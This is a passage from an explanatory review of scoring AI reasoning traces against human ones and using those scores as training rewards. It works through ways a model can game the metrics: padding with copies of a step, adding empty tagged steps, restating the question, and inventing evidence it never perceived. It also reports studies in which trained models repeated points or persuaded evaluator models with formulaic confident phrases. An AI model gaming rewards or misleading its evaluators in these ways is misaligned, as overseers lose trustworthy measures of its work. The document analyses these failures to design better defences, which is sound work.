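Recall has the opposite weakness to precision, because adding steps can't lower it. Suppose a model without access to the sound adds five guesses: that the woman's voice rises, falls, shakes, breaks and goes quiet. If the guess that it rises has a similarity of 0.90 to h2, recall becomes (0.80 + 0.90 + 0.70)/3 = 0.80, even though some of the guesses contradict each other and the correct one was luck.

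F1 partly resists both tricks. Keeping only m1, for example, lowers it from 0.59 to 0.56. But when precision is an average over steps, a model can raise F1 by padding its trace with copies of its best step. Seven extra copies of m1 raise precision to (8 × 0.80 + 0.30 + 0.70)/10 = 0.74 and leave recall at 0.58, so F1 rises to 0.65. Barrios and Jin's one-to-one matching would prevent this because only one copy could pair with h1. Under their rule, the padding would lower F1 from 0.67 to 0.31.

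A model can match the human label sequence exactly with steps that would fit almost any video. It could write "I can see the scene" (visual), "I can hear her voice" (vocal) and "I know how people behave" (outside knowledge). Where models tag their own steps, as in Social Genome, changing the tag on the kitchen step from visual to vocal would have the same effect on the score as rewriting the step.

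Restating the question can raise whole-trace similarity because both traces are about the question. Suppose that the two traces have a similarity of 0.60, and that the question "Why did the woman react?" has a similarity of 0.65 to the human trace and 0.50 to the model's. If the model adds the question to its trace, and the aggregate is the sum of the two embeddings scaled to length 1, the new similarity is

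$$\frac{0.60+0.65}{\sqrt{1+1+2\times 0.50}}=\frac{1.25}{1.73}=0.72$$

The combination of the question and the original model trace is closer to the human trace than either is alone, because the two differ from the human trace in different ways and these differences partly cancel when they are added. The effect could be smaller or absent with other similarities. Mathur and colleagues remove lines that only repeat the question, which blocks the simplest version of this trick, but a model could still work the question into its first observation.

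Whole-trace similarity would be a poor reward even if no model used such tricks. Sun and colleagues found that it did not separate pairs of traces that shared a wrong answer from pairs that shared the right one. The quarter of pairs with the lowest whole-trace similarity contained 28.9% of the shared errors, barely more than the 25% expected in a random quarter. Training on this score would therefore do little to favor correct answers. They warn against training on their step-by-step scores too, because traces can be made to agree without improving the reasoning behind them. They also advise against using the scores to rank languages or to decide who gets access to a service.

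### Human examples in a prompt

A score can also rise without better reasoning even when nobody is trying to raise it. In Social Genome, Mathur and colleagues tested whether worked examples would help models reason about social scenes. They put up to 16 example questions in the prompt, each with a human-written trace.

Several models' label sequences became more human-like when the prompt included examples. Gemini 1.5 Flash's DifferenceSequence score rose from 0.46 without examples to 0.53 with four, and LLaVA-Video's rose from 0.38 to 0.49. GPT-4o's score rose once the prompt had more than two examples. But the models' answers generally got worse as the number of examples increased, except for GPT-4o's, which were slightly better with 16. The scores for shared meaning did not improve with more examples either, so the content of the traces came no closer to that of the human ones.

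The examples apparently showed the models what a human trace looks like, including how people apply the tags. Mathur and colleagues conclude that human examples can help produce traces with a more human-like structure. The higher scores are a real gain for that purpose, but they are not evidence of better social reasoning. This is close to causal Goodhart. Among the models without examples, those with more human-like sequences also answered more questions correctly, but changing the sequences did not change accuracy in the same direction.

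The fall in accuracy may have a separate cause. Examples make the prompt longer, and the two weakest models, Video-ChatGPT and VideoChat2, can take in the least text and the fewest video frames. Mathur and colleagues suggest another explanation, that social reasoning follows implicit rules a model cannot easily infer from a few cases. Either way, the structural score rose while the answers got worse.

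### A judge trained to write human-like critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of what happens when similarity to human reasoning becomes a training reward. The researchers trained judge models, which read a question and two chatbot responses, write a critique and choose the better response. These critiques are the same kind of text as in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, described earlier. They are shorter than most reasoning traces but, like those traces, they give the reasons for a choice.

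Developers usually train such judges by rewarding the right choice. With only two options, a judge can be right half the time by guessing, and training then reinforces whatever critique came with a correct guess. In one example, the judge and the human expert preferred the same account of the causes of the French Revolution. The expert chose it because the other account contained historical errors, but the judge wrote that both accounts were factually correct and praised the better one for its structure.

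Models often seem to choose correctly but give flawed critiques. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, 26% of its critiques counted as flawed, compared with 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised judge. A critique counted as flawed if it did not resemble the human expert's closely enough, so some of these critiques may have given good reasons that the expert did not mention.

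#### Choosing the similarity measure

Before training, Wang and colleagues tested several ways of recognising a good critique automatically. They labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and counted how often each method matched their labels. In one method, a language model judged the critique without seeing a human one. In the others, it compared the critique with the human one, using either all the arguments or only the core arguments, which are strong enough to justify the choice on their own. The table gives the number of matches out of 49.

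| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgement | 36 | 24 | 13 |
| All arguments, F1 | 42 | 38 | 37 |
| All arguments, recall | 46 | 40 | 37 |
| All arguments, precision | 39 | 36 | 38 |
| Core arguments, F1 | 45 | 42 | 36 |
| Core arguments, recall | 45 | 42 | 36 |
| Core arguments, precision | 44 | 40 | 37 |

Access to a human critique helped a lot, especially with the weaker models. It is much less clear whether recall, precision or F1 is the best choice, since the top method, recall over all arguments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat F1 over core arguments by a single case. Wang and colleagues chose core arguments and F1 with GPT-5 mini, which agreed with them in 42 cases and costs much less than Gemini.

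#### The reward

The judge earns a bonus for similarity if the F1 between its core arguments and the human expert's is above one half. Let $B$ be 1 when the judge earns this bonus and 0 when it does not. The full reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format}\\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong}\\ 1+\lambda B & \text{if the choice is right}\end{cases}$$

The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. A judge that makes the wrong choice gets no credit for similarity, which is a form of gating.

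The threshold limits how much a judge can gain by raising its similarity score. Suppose the same rule applied to the running example, with m1 matching h1 and m3 matching h3. The original trace has an F1 of 0.67 and would earn the bonus. Deleting the kitchen step would raise F1 to 0.80 but not increase the bonus. Keeping only m1 would give an F1 of exactly 0.50 and lose the bonus.

GPT-5 mini does the comparison in training, following fairly detailed instructions. Two arguments match only if they have the same meaning and take the same side, so praise for response A cannot match praise for response B. Each argument can match only once. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a harmful statement, only that argument counts.

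Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training examples had human critiques. Giving the bonus on those examples and the ordinary reward on the rest worked worse than giving no bonus, which Wang and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals. So they trained a second model to predict the reward for examples without a human critique, and kept updating it as the judge's writing changed.

#### The gains

The main comparison uses a judge with 7 billion parameters and seven benchmarks. These are the average scores:

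| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.1% |
| Reward for the right choice only | 61.6% |
| Reward for the right choice and similarity | 63.4% |

The averages come from the individual results that Wang and colleagues publish. Their own average for the last row, 64.8%, leaves out one of the seven benchmarks. The similarity bonus added 1.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 points from rewarding the right choice, but it raised the score on every benchmark, by 0.4 to 3.2 points.

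Two further tests are more convincing evidence of better judgement because they did not measure similarity to human critiques. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised chatbot responses under instructions to change only what a judge's critique asked for. Revisions based on critiques from the similarity-trained judge solved 87.2% of a set of programming problems, compared with 82.3% for the judge trained on choices alone. On mathematics problems the difference was smaller (68.4% against 67.0%). In the other test, each judge supplied the reward for training a chatbot. Four language models then compared the two chatbots' responses. On average, they preferred the chatbot trained with the similarity-trained judge 52% of the time and the other 39%, with the rest ties. The preferred chatbot wrote shorter responses, so a bias towards long answers doesn't explain the result.

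The similarity-trained judge also used a wider vocabulary, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs against 1,633. It used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of more precise criticism, but the judge could equally have learned to sound like the human experts. The results of the revision test make it unlikely that it learned only style.

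#### The failures

Wang and colleagues first tried recall, the method that did best in the 49-case test, but it failed in training. The judge learned to write many critical points, since more points meant more chances to match one of the human's. Its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

The test could not have predicted this, because the judge models that wrote the 49 critiques were not rewarded for recall. Among such critiques, one that covers most of the expert's points is usually good. Training then produced critiques unlike any of the 49, which makes this a case of extremal Goodhart. A measure's accuracy on existing texts is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform as a reward.

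F1 worked for longer but also failed eventually. Late in extended training runs, the judge kept repeating the same critical point. Its responses became extremely long and its similarity reward rose implausibly, while its reward for right choices declined. Repetition should not have helped, because GPT-5 mini was instructed to count only *unique* arguments. Perhaps it miscounted in very long texts, or the second model, which predicts rewards without a human critique, overrated them. Wang and colleagues don't say which. To prevent this, they had GPT-5 mini check for repetition first and give a score of zero if it found any.

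That remedy blocks the exploit they had seen, but a judge might find another, such as repeating a point in different words. They also don't report how often the repetition occurred or how far the results fell.

### Training on the order of steps

Lee and colleagues used their structural score, TACReward, as a training reward. The reference solutions came from a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, so they tested whether structural similarity works as a reward, but not whether human-like structure does.

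Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using four reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, RLOO, GRPO and GSPO). PPO normally uses a second network to estimate how well the model is likely to do, while the other three compare several attempts at the same problem. Every run lasted 240 steps and rewarded correct answers and the right format. Half the runs added the TACReward score to that reward. The table gives the average results on five mathematics tests.

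| Algorithm | Without TACReward | With TACReward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 22.3 | 20.8 |
| RLOO | 20.4 | 21.6 |
| GRPO | 19.9 | 22.5 |
| GSPO | 17.2 | 30.7 |

The model scored 19.4 before any of this training. Lee and colleagues report higher averages for the untrained model (24.3) and for GSPO with TACReward (32.5), but those include two tests that they left out of the other averages because models may have seen the questions before. With the same five tests throughout, TACReward improved the GSPO result by 79% rather than the 89% they report. Their figures also put every trained model except GSPO with TACReward below the untrained one, but only plain GSPO scores lower when all the averages use the same five tests.

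More than half of the large gain in average score with GSPO comes from one small test, a Korean university entrance examination, where the score rose from 16.7% to 53.3%. Scores on this test move in steps of one thirtieth, so the rise amounts to 11 questions out of 30. Without this test, the average would still have risen from 17.3 to 25.1. Part of the gain also comes from the low starting point, since plain GSPO had made the model slightly worse.

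The loss with PPO comes entirely from the same examination, where TACReward reduced the number of correct answers from 11 to 7. On the other four tests, the PPO average rose from 18.7 to 20.2. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to PPO's need for frequent rewards during a solution, and the success with GSPO to GSPO and TACReward both treating a whole solution as one unit. These explanations are plausible, but the differences could partly be chance.

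Lee and colleagues then trained two stronger models with GSPO and TACReward for 3,000 steps. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on the five tests rose from 40.8 to 52.2, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rose from 32.2 to 33.7. The similarity score and the share of correct answers both rose during training. The published test results don't include the same models trained for as long with GSPO alone, so readers cannot tell from them how much of the improvement came from structural similarity.

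In another experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced the teacher with weaker models. The least accurate teacher solved 68% of the training problems, compared with 94% for DeepSeek-R1, but the models that learned from the different teachers had fairly similar results. Lee and colleagues conclude that the pattern of a solution is informative even when its answer is wrong. However, all the trained models in this experiment solved between 44% and 50% of a standard set of mathematics problems, while the paper elsewhere gives 69% for the same starting model before training. Either the starting model was different or the training made it worse, so the experiment only weakly supports the conclusion.

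The clearest signs of gaming appeared when Lee and colleagues rewarded only half of the structural score. Fitness falls when a solution leaves out the teacher's activities, and models trained on fitness alone wrote longer solutions. Precision falls when a solution leaves room for activities that the teacher did not use, and models trained on precision alone wrote shorter solutions with fewer kinds of activity. Lee and colleagues had predicted both effects. The longer solutions resemble the excess critical points that Wang and colleagues saw when they rewarded recall, and the shorter ones resemble the trace that keeps only m1.

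| Reward added to GSPO | Average on five tests |
|---|---|
| None | 17.2 |
| Fitness only | 24.3 |
| Precision only | 26.7 |
| Both | 30.7 |

Even so, rewarding fitness or precision alone gave better results than no structural reward. A model can evidently learn something useful from a score that also pushes it towards an exploit, at least for a while. These runs lasted only 240 steps, and the repetition in Wang and colleagues' experiment appeared late in training, so longer runs with either reward alone might have ended differently.

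## What several measures together protect against

Each exploit in the previous section raises one score, but most also lower another. This is the main argument for using several measures together, since a trace that games one score should look odd on the others. The table shows how the scores change for the trace about the surprised woman under each exploit, and includes a genuine improvement for comparison.

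| Model's trace | Step precision | Step recall | F1 | Close matches | DifferenceSequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (m1, m2, m3) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Without the kitchen step | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Only m1, the movement | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.50 |
| m1 ten times | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 10 | 0.15 |
| Seven extra copies of m1 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 9 | 0.31 |

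Deleting the irrelevant step about the kitchen lowers none of the scores. Keeping only m1 gives the highest precision in the table but lowers every other score. Ten copies of m1 produce ten close matches, but nine of the "visual" labels have no counterpart in the human trace, so DifferenceSequence drops sharply. The repetition also lowers the order score from 0.48 to 0, because identical steps have no order to compare. The seven extra copies that raised F1 also cut DifferenceSequence by more than half.

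*TRACE* (2026), a different paper from *TRACES*, describes how a small model's reasoning changed as measures were added to its training reward one at a time. Its score rates a trace as an argument, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's division of arguments into parts such as claims and evidence. With this score as the only reward, the model's traces shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. Adding a reward for length stopped the shrinking, but the model then wrote well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant. A third reward, based on whether the answer was correct rather than on the trace, reduced both problems. These preliminary experiments suggest that adding a second measure of the trace can block one exploit but still allow another.

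### What low correlations show

A second score helps only if it provides information that the first does not. Using step precision with ROSCOE's reasoning alignment, for example, would add nothing over using either alone, because one is a rescaled version of the other.

Sun and colleagues tested whether their three scores overlap in this way. In 9,039 pairs of traces that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for yes-or-no questions, content correlated at 0.30 with order and 0.33 with whole-trace similarity, while order and whole-trace similarity were nearly uncorrelated. Across all 18 evaluations, the average rank correlation between content and whole-trace similarity ranged from 0.21 to 0.45.

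The scores also rank models differently. On science problems, Qwen3-32B had the highest content score of the six models (0.629) but only the fourth-highest order score (0.332), while Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest order score (0.470). Rankings of the 21 language pairs by whole-trace similarity were similar across question sets, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.98. For rankings by content score, the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.55, so the content score seems to depend more on the task.

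Some of this independence could be noise, since a random number would also correlate weakly with everything. That is unlikely for the content and order measures, because both agreed moderately with the readers' ratings described earlier. Whole-trace similarity did not, so its low correlation with the other two is a poor reason to add it.

Even scores that are informative and uncorrelated can be easy to game together. Suppose three scores are independent and a model writes 10,000 traces. By chance, about ten of these will be in the top tenth on all three scores, and anyone who selects for high scores will pick them. Such traces are rarer when the scores are independent, but someone can still find more of them by generating more traces.

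Correlations also describe traces that nobody has tried to optimise, in which content and order vary fairly separately. But a model that had memorised the human trace could recite it and get a perfect score on both. Something similar can happen without gaming. The traces described earlier, in which Claude Opus 4.6 made the same mistake about the Foreign and Commonwealth Office in seven languages, scored high on whole-trace similarity as well as on content (0.887, against 0.818 for correct answers to the same questions).

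### Evidence that the model never had

Suppose the model in the running example adds the step "Her voice sounds different", tagged as vocal, between the kitchen step and the interpretation step. The model has no access to the sound and is guessing from the picture. The new step's similarity is 0.10 to h1, 0.60 to h2 and 0.10 to h3.

| Score | Without the guess | With the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Step precision | 0.60 | 0.60 |
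| Step recall | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| F1 with one-to-one matching | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Label similarity, plain edit distance | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| DifferenceSequence | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Order of matching steps | 0.48 | 0.66 |

(The plain edit distance is 1 in both cases, and dividing it by the length of the longer sequence gives 1 − 1/3 and 1 − 1/4.)

Precision stays the same, and every other measure in the table rises. One-to-one matching, which stopped the padding with copies of m1, gives the guess full credit because h2 had no partner before. Comparing graphs doesn't help much either. The graph similarity stays at 0.60 if no other step relies on the guess, and it would rise to 0.83 if the model rewrote its last step to cite the voice.

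The scores agree because they all compare the model's text with the human text, and none compares either text with the video. The person who wrote h2 heard the woman's voice, but someone who heard nothing could have written the same sentence. For the same reason, if the human had misheard the woman, a model that made the same mistake would score higher on every measure.

Social Genome contains a real example of this. Of the models Mathur and colleagues tested, only Gemini 1.5 Flash processed the videos' sound, but the others also cited how people's voices sounded. When the prompt contained no examples, LongVA, which received no audio, shared the most vocal steps with the human traces, at 0.52 per trace compared with 0.44 for Gemini. Gemini was ahead once the prompt contained examples, so LongVA's lead may reflect the prompt more than the models. But a reader who took this measure as evidence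 that a model used the sound would have ranked LongVA first in the test without examples.

Such guesses are often right, because a person who looks frustrated usually sounds frustrated too. This makes them hard to catch, even for people. Mathur and colleagues' annotators gave LongVA's sampled traces full marks for correct tags. It is unclear whether any of those traces mentioned a voice, but an annotator who can hear the video has no reason to object to an accurate description of a voice unless they know that the model received only pictures.

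### Averages, minimums, thresholds and gates

Choosing between traces or training a model with several scores requires a rule for combining them. The next table compares three rules. One of the cases it includes is the exploit in which a model writes empty steps with the right labels, such as "I can see the scene". For this exploit, we assume that each empty step and each human step has a best match of 0.45.

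| Model's trace | Precision | Recall | DifferenceSequence | Average | Minimum | All above 0.55? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 | yes |
| Only m1 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.43 | no |
| Empty steps, right labels | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.45 | no |
| Original plus the guessed voice | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.60 | yes |

In an average, a high score can make up for a low one. The trace of empty steps therefore scores higher than the original, although it contains nothing about the woman. Averages also depend on the scale of each score. If one score varies between 0.4 and 0.5 and another between 0 and 1, the ranking depends mostly on the second, whatever weights the designer intended.

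The minimum doesn't allow this kind of compensation and puts the empty steps well below the original. But the lowest score then determines the result, even when it is low for a harmless reason, such as a valid argument in a different order. Requiring every score to pass a threshold has a similar effect, and it removes some of the incentive to exaggerate because a model gains nothing by raising a score further once it has passed. But a trace that just misses the threshold is treated no better than nonsense.

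Under gating, the other scores count only if a trace meets one condition. The usual condition is a correct answer, as in the similarity bonus that Wang and colleagues gave their judge models. All four traces in the table could accompany the right answer and so pass this gate, including the one with the guessed voice. Only a gate that tested whether the model had heard anything would stop that trace.

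### When the easier reward takes over

Gating has a clear advantage when one reward is easier to earn than another. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers combine a primary reward, such as one for correct answers, with an auxiliary reward, such as one for brevity.

Their mathematical model has a single problem and two rewards, each of which an attempt either earns or doesn't. The AI model being trained can do nothing useful, pursue the auxiliary reward or try to solve the problem. Here are the chances of each outcome for the two useful strategies, with one of the settings that Li and colleagues use:

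| Strategy | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue the auxiliary reward | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Solve the problem | 10% | 81% | 0% | 9% |

Solving the problem gives a correct answer 91% of the time, while pursuing the auxiliary reward gives one only 10% of the time. If the combined reward is the average of the correctness and auxiliary rewards, solving the problem earns 0.10 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505, and pursuing the auxiliary reward earns 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55. Training on the average therefore favours the strategy that is usually wrong, because it always earns the auxiliary reward.

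In general, let $\eta$ be the chance that an attempt earns both rewards, and $\rho$ the chance that the problem-solving strategy gets the answer right in the remaining cases. Let $f$ be the rule for combining the rewards, so that $f(1,0)$ is the combined reward for a correct answer alone. The auxiliary strategy's advantage is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\bigl[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\bigr]$$

This is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are below 1. With the numbers above it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045, the difference between 0.55 and 0.505.

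Li and colleagues prove that training then always ends with the auxiliary strategy, even if the AI model starts out mostly solving the problem. The theorem covers every symmetric rule (one that treats the two rewards alike) that scores earning one reward higher than earning none, and never scores earning both lower than earning one. It applies to GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. The proof follows the average course of training, ignoring random variation between runs, and assumes that the auxiliary strategy always earns its reward.

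A similarity bonus could roughly meet these conditions. If a model can write human-looking steps more reliably than it can find correct answers, adding the bonus to the reward for correctness would push it towards writing those steps. But trace similarity is usually a matter of degree, and the model may have no strategy that earns the bonus every time. Where the reward for correctness is easier to earn, as it may be when a judge chooses between two responses, there is no longer the same reason to expect the model to favour similarity.

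GRPO can undo the effect of giving the auxiliary reward a small weight. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight attempts at a hard problem all fail, and four of them earn an auxiliary reward with a weight of 0.1. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the four attempts that earned the reward count as +1 and the other four as −1. A weight of 0.5 would give the same result.

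Li and colleagues instead use a gated rule. For a primary reward $R_P$ and an auxiliary reward $R_A$, it is

$$R=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda$ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct answer earns 0.5, and a correct answer that also earns the auxiliary reward gets 1. In the same mathematical model, training with this rule always ends with the problem-solving strategy, as long as that strategy has some chance of success beyond the cases that earn both rewards.

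The rule requires a primary reward. Li and colleagues choose it by training the model briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the model's behaviour least, on the theory that large changes often mean the model has found a shortcut. This method picked correctness in every setting they tested. For reasoning traces with an answer key, developers could simply name correctness as the primary reward.

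#### The experiments

Li and colleagues tested the rules by training language models on mathematics problems. In one setting, responses earned the auxiliary reward if they were shorter than 200 tokens. In another, they earned it if the final answer was negative, which imitates a faulty grader. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B as the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct (pass@4).

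| Combination rule | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: tokens per response | Negative answers: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Addition, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With addition, the model learned to write a bare guess of about nine tokens. With gating, it kept most of its accuracy and wrote responses 44% shorter than the model trained on correctness alone. The weighted sum worked for negative answers in this model but failed in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, where pass@4 was 0.040, so a weight that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another.

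The theorem doesn't cover the failure of the minimum rule. Under this rule, short wrong answers and long correct ones both earn nothing, so a brief guess that is occasionally right may be the easiest way to earn any credit. Applied to traces, the minimum of correctness and similarity would give no credit to a correct solution that takes an unusual route, while the gated rule would still give it half.

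The auxiliary rewards in these experiments were for length, the sign of the answer and, in programming tasks, running time, not for trace similarity. A model can earn all of them with almost no work. A nine-token trace would rarely have high recall against a human one, so a model trained on similarity might fail more slowly or in a different way. The experiments do show that a sum of sensible-looking rewards can destroy the ability it was meant to improve.

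*LongTraceRL* (2026) comes somewhat closer to reasoning traces. It trains models to answer questions about long texts, with one reward for the answer and another for meeting a list of criteria, called a rubric. Giving the rubric reward only to correct answers produced an average score of 59.0 across its tests, compared with 57.1 when every response could earn it. Rewarding every response pushed the model towards listing names and other items from the text that resembled the expected ones, and the model did worse on both rewards separately. Its combined reward was still higher because wrong answers could also earn rubric points, so a developer who watched only the combined reward would have preferred the worse model.

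A gate's condition limits how well it protects against gaming. Social Genome's questions have four options, so a blind guess would open the gate a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues' judge still learned to repeat itself late in training, even though its similarity bonus was already gated.

### Panels of evaluators

Another way to use several measures is to ask several language models for a verdict. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), an evaluator model receives a solution to a school mathematics problem and the question "Is the answer correct?", but not the answer key. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigns to "Yes".

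At first, the accuracy of the model being trained, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly matching that of a version trained with the answer key. When Rentschler and Roberts trained it for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy dropped sharply. The model had learned to persuade the evaluator. Its solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer many times and included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

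Rentschler and Roberts then used four evaluators, hoping they would have different weaknesses: the model being trained and fixed models from three other developers. The reward was the average of their log-probabilities, so one very low probability reduced it more than it would reduce an ordinary average of probabilities. For example, if three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.90 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of 0.29.

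The reward became smoother, but the collapse still happened. The model learned to write wrong solutions in ways that most of the evaluators accepted. The four evaluators came from different developers, but they answered the same question about the same text and evidently shared a tendency to agree with confident statements. Larger evaluators might have delayed the collapse. The experiment did not test a panel whose evaluators answered different questions.

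Earlier research had reached a similar conclusion. Developers train reward models to predict which responses people prefer, and by 2024 researchers were combining several of these models to make the reward harder to exploit. Li and colleagues summarize this work as showing that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members share systematic errors.

The problem predates large language models' chains of thought. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how researchers trained text generators on word-overlap scores such as ROUGE and got unnatural text that scored well. They responded by adding more rewards or mixing in ordinary training on human text. Switching to scores based on meaning reduced the problem considerably because, despite other weaknesses, these scores measured something that word counts had missed. Adding another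 encoder, or another judge with the same instructions, would help much less.

### Using the scores in practice

The simplest precaution is to report the scores separately. Many of the failures described above showed up as a disagreement between two numbers, such as rising reward and falling accuracy, which a single combined figure would have hidden. The guess about the woman's voice did not show up this way, because no score fell. Sun and colleagues' reader studies support the same advice for comparisons that involve no training.

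It also helps to consider how a model could game each score before choosing which to use. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to find explanations for evidence, rates candidate scores by how easily a change of style or a longer trace could raise them. It selects one score that measures how much of the evidence a trace covers and another that measures the direction of reasoning between evidence and explanation. The ratings are estimates made before training, so they can rule out an obviously weak score but can't show that the remaining ones are safe.

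Some measures should stay out of training altogether. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics can share methods but that, because of Goodhart's law, neither should replace the other. Gehrmann did not test this experimentally. Rentschler and Roberts' study shows the benefit of keeping a measure out of the reward, since accuracy against the answer key revealed a collapse that the four evaluators' average reward did not.

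The reserved measure has to depend on different features of the trace than the reward does. If developers trained a model on step recall and kept DifferenceSequence for evaluation, the guess about the woman's voice would raise both scores. Developers would also have to avoid consulting the reserved measure too often, because repeatedly keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it is optimising for it by hand.

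Using several human references for each question would address a different weakness, the dependence on one person's account. Suppose a second viewer mentions the woman's hands and says nothing about her voice. A model that also noticed her hands would now get credit, and the guess about the voice would match only one of the two references. But if most viewers mention the voice, the guess would match most of their traces. Scoring a trace only against the closest reference would make gaming easier, because each additional reference gives the model another target to match. The experiments by Li and colleagues and by Rentschler and Roberts used no human traces, so they offer no evidence on whether several references would help.

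Checking answers independently has the best experimental support. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their long training run but gave the evaluator the correct answers to some of the problems. Accuracy remained stable when it had 10% of the answers, and declined slightly but did not collapse when it had only 1%. The improvement in *TRACE* after the reward for correct answers also supports independent checking. These results are encouraging for subjects where answer keys are expensive, although both studies used school mathematics, in which an answer is clearly right or wrong.

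A correct answer doesn't show that the evidence was real, so that needs a separate check. For the video, an evaluator could remove the sound or replace the woman's voice with a calm one, then have the model explain the scene again. If the new trace still says that her voice sounds different, the model was not relying on what it heard. Nwadike and colleagues propose this test for single steps, and here it is applied to the input. Comparing the trace with the original video would be a weaker check, because a lucky guess would pass. Social Genome's models without audio show why the check matters, but Mathur and colleagues did not vary the sound for a model that could hear it.

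People should also read samples of the traces, particularly those with the highest scores, which are the most likely to contain exploits. Rentschler and Roberts discovered what their model had learned by reading its traces, since they could tell from the numbers only that something had gone wrong. Readers can easily spot a point repeated twenty times or a stock phrase in place of a calculation. They are less likely to notice that a plausible remark about a voice is invented, unless they are told that the model was given a silent film.
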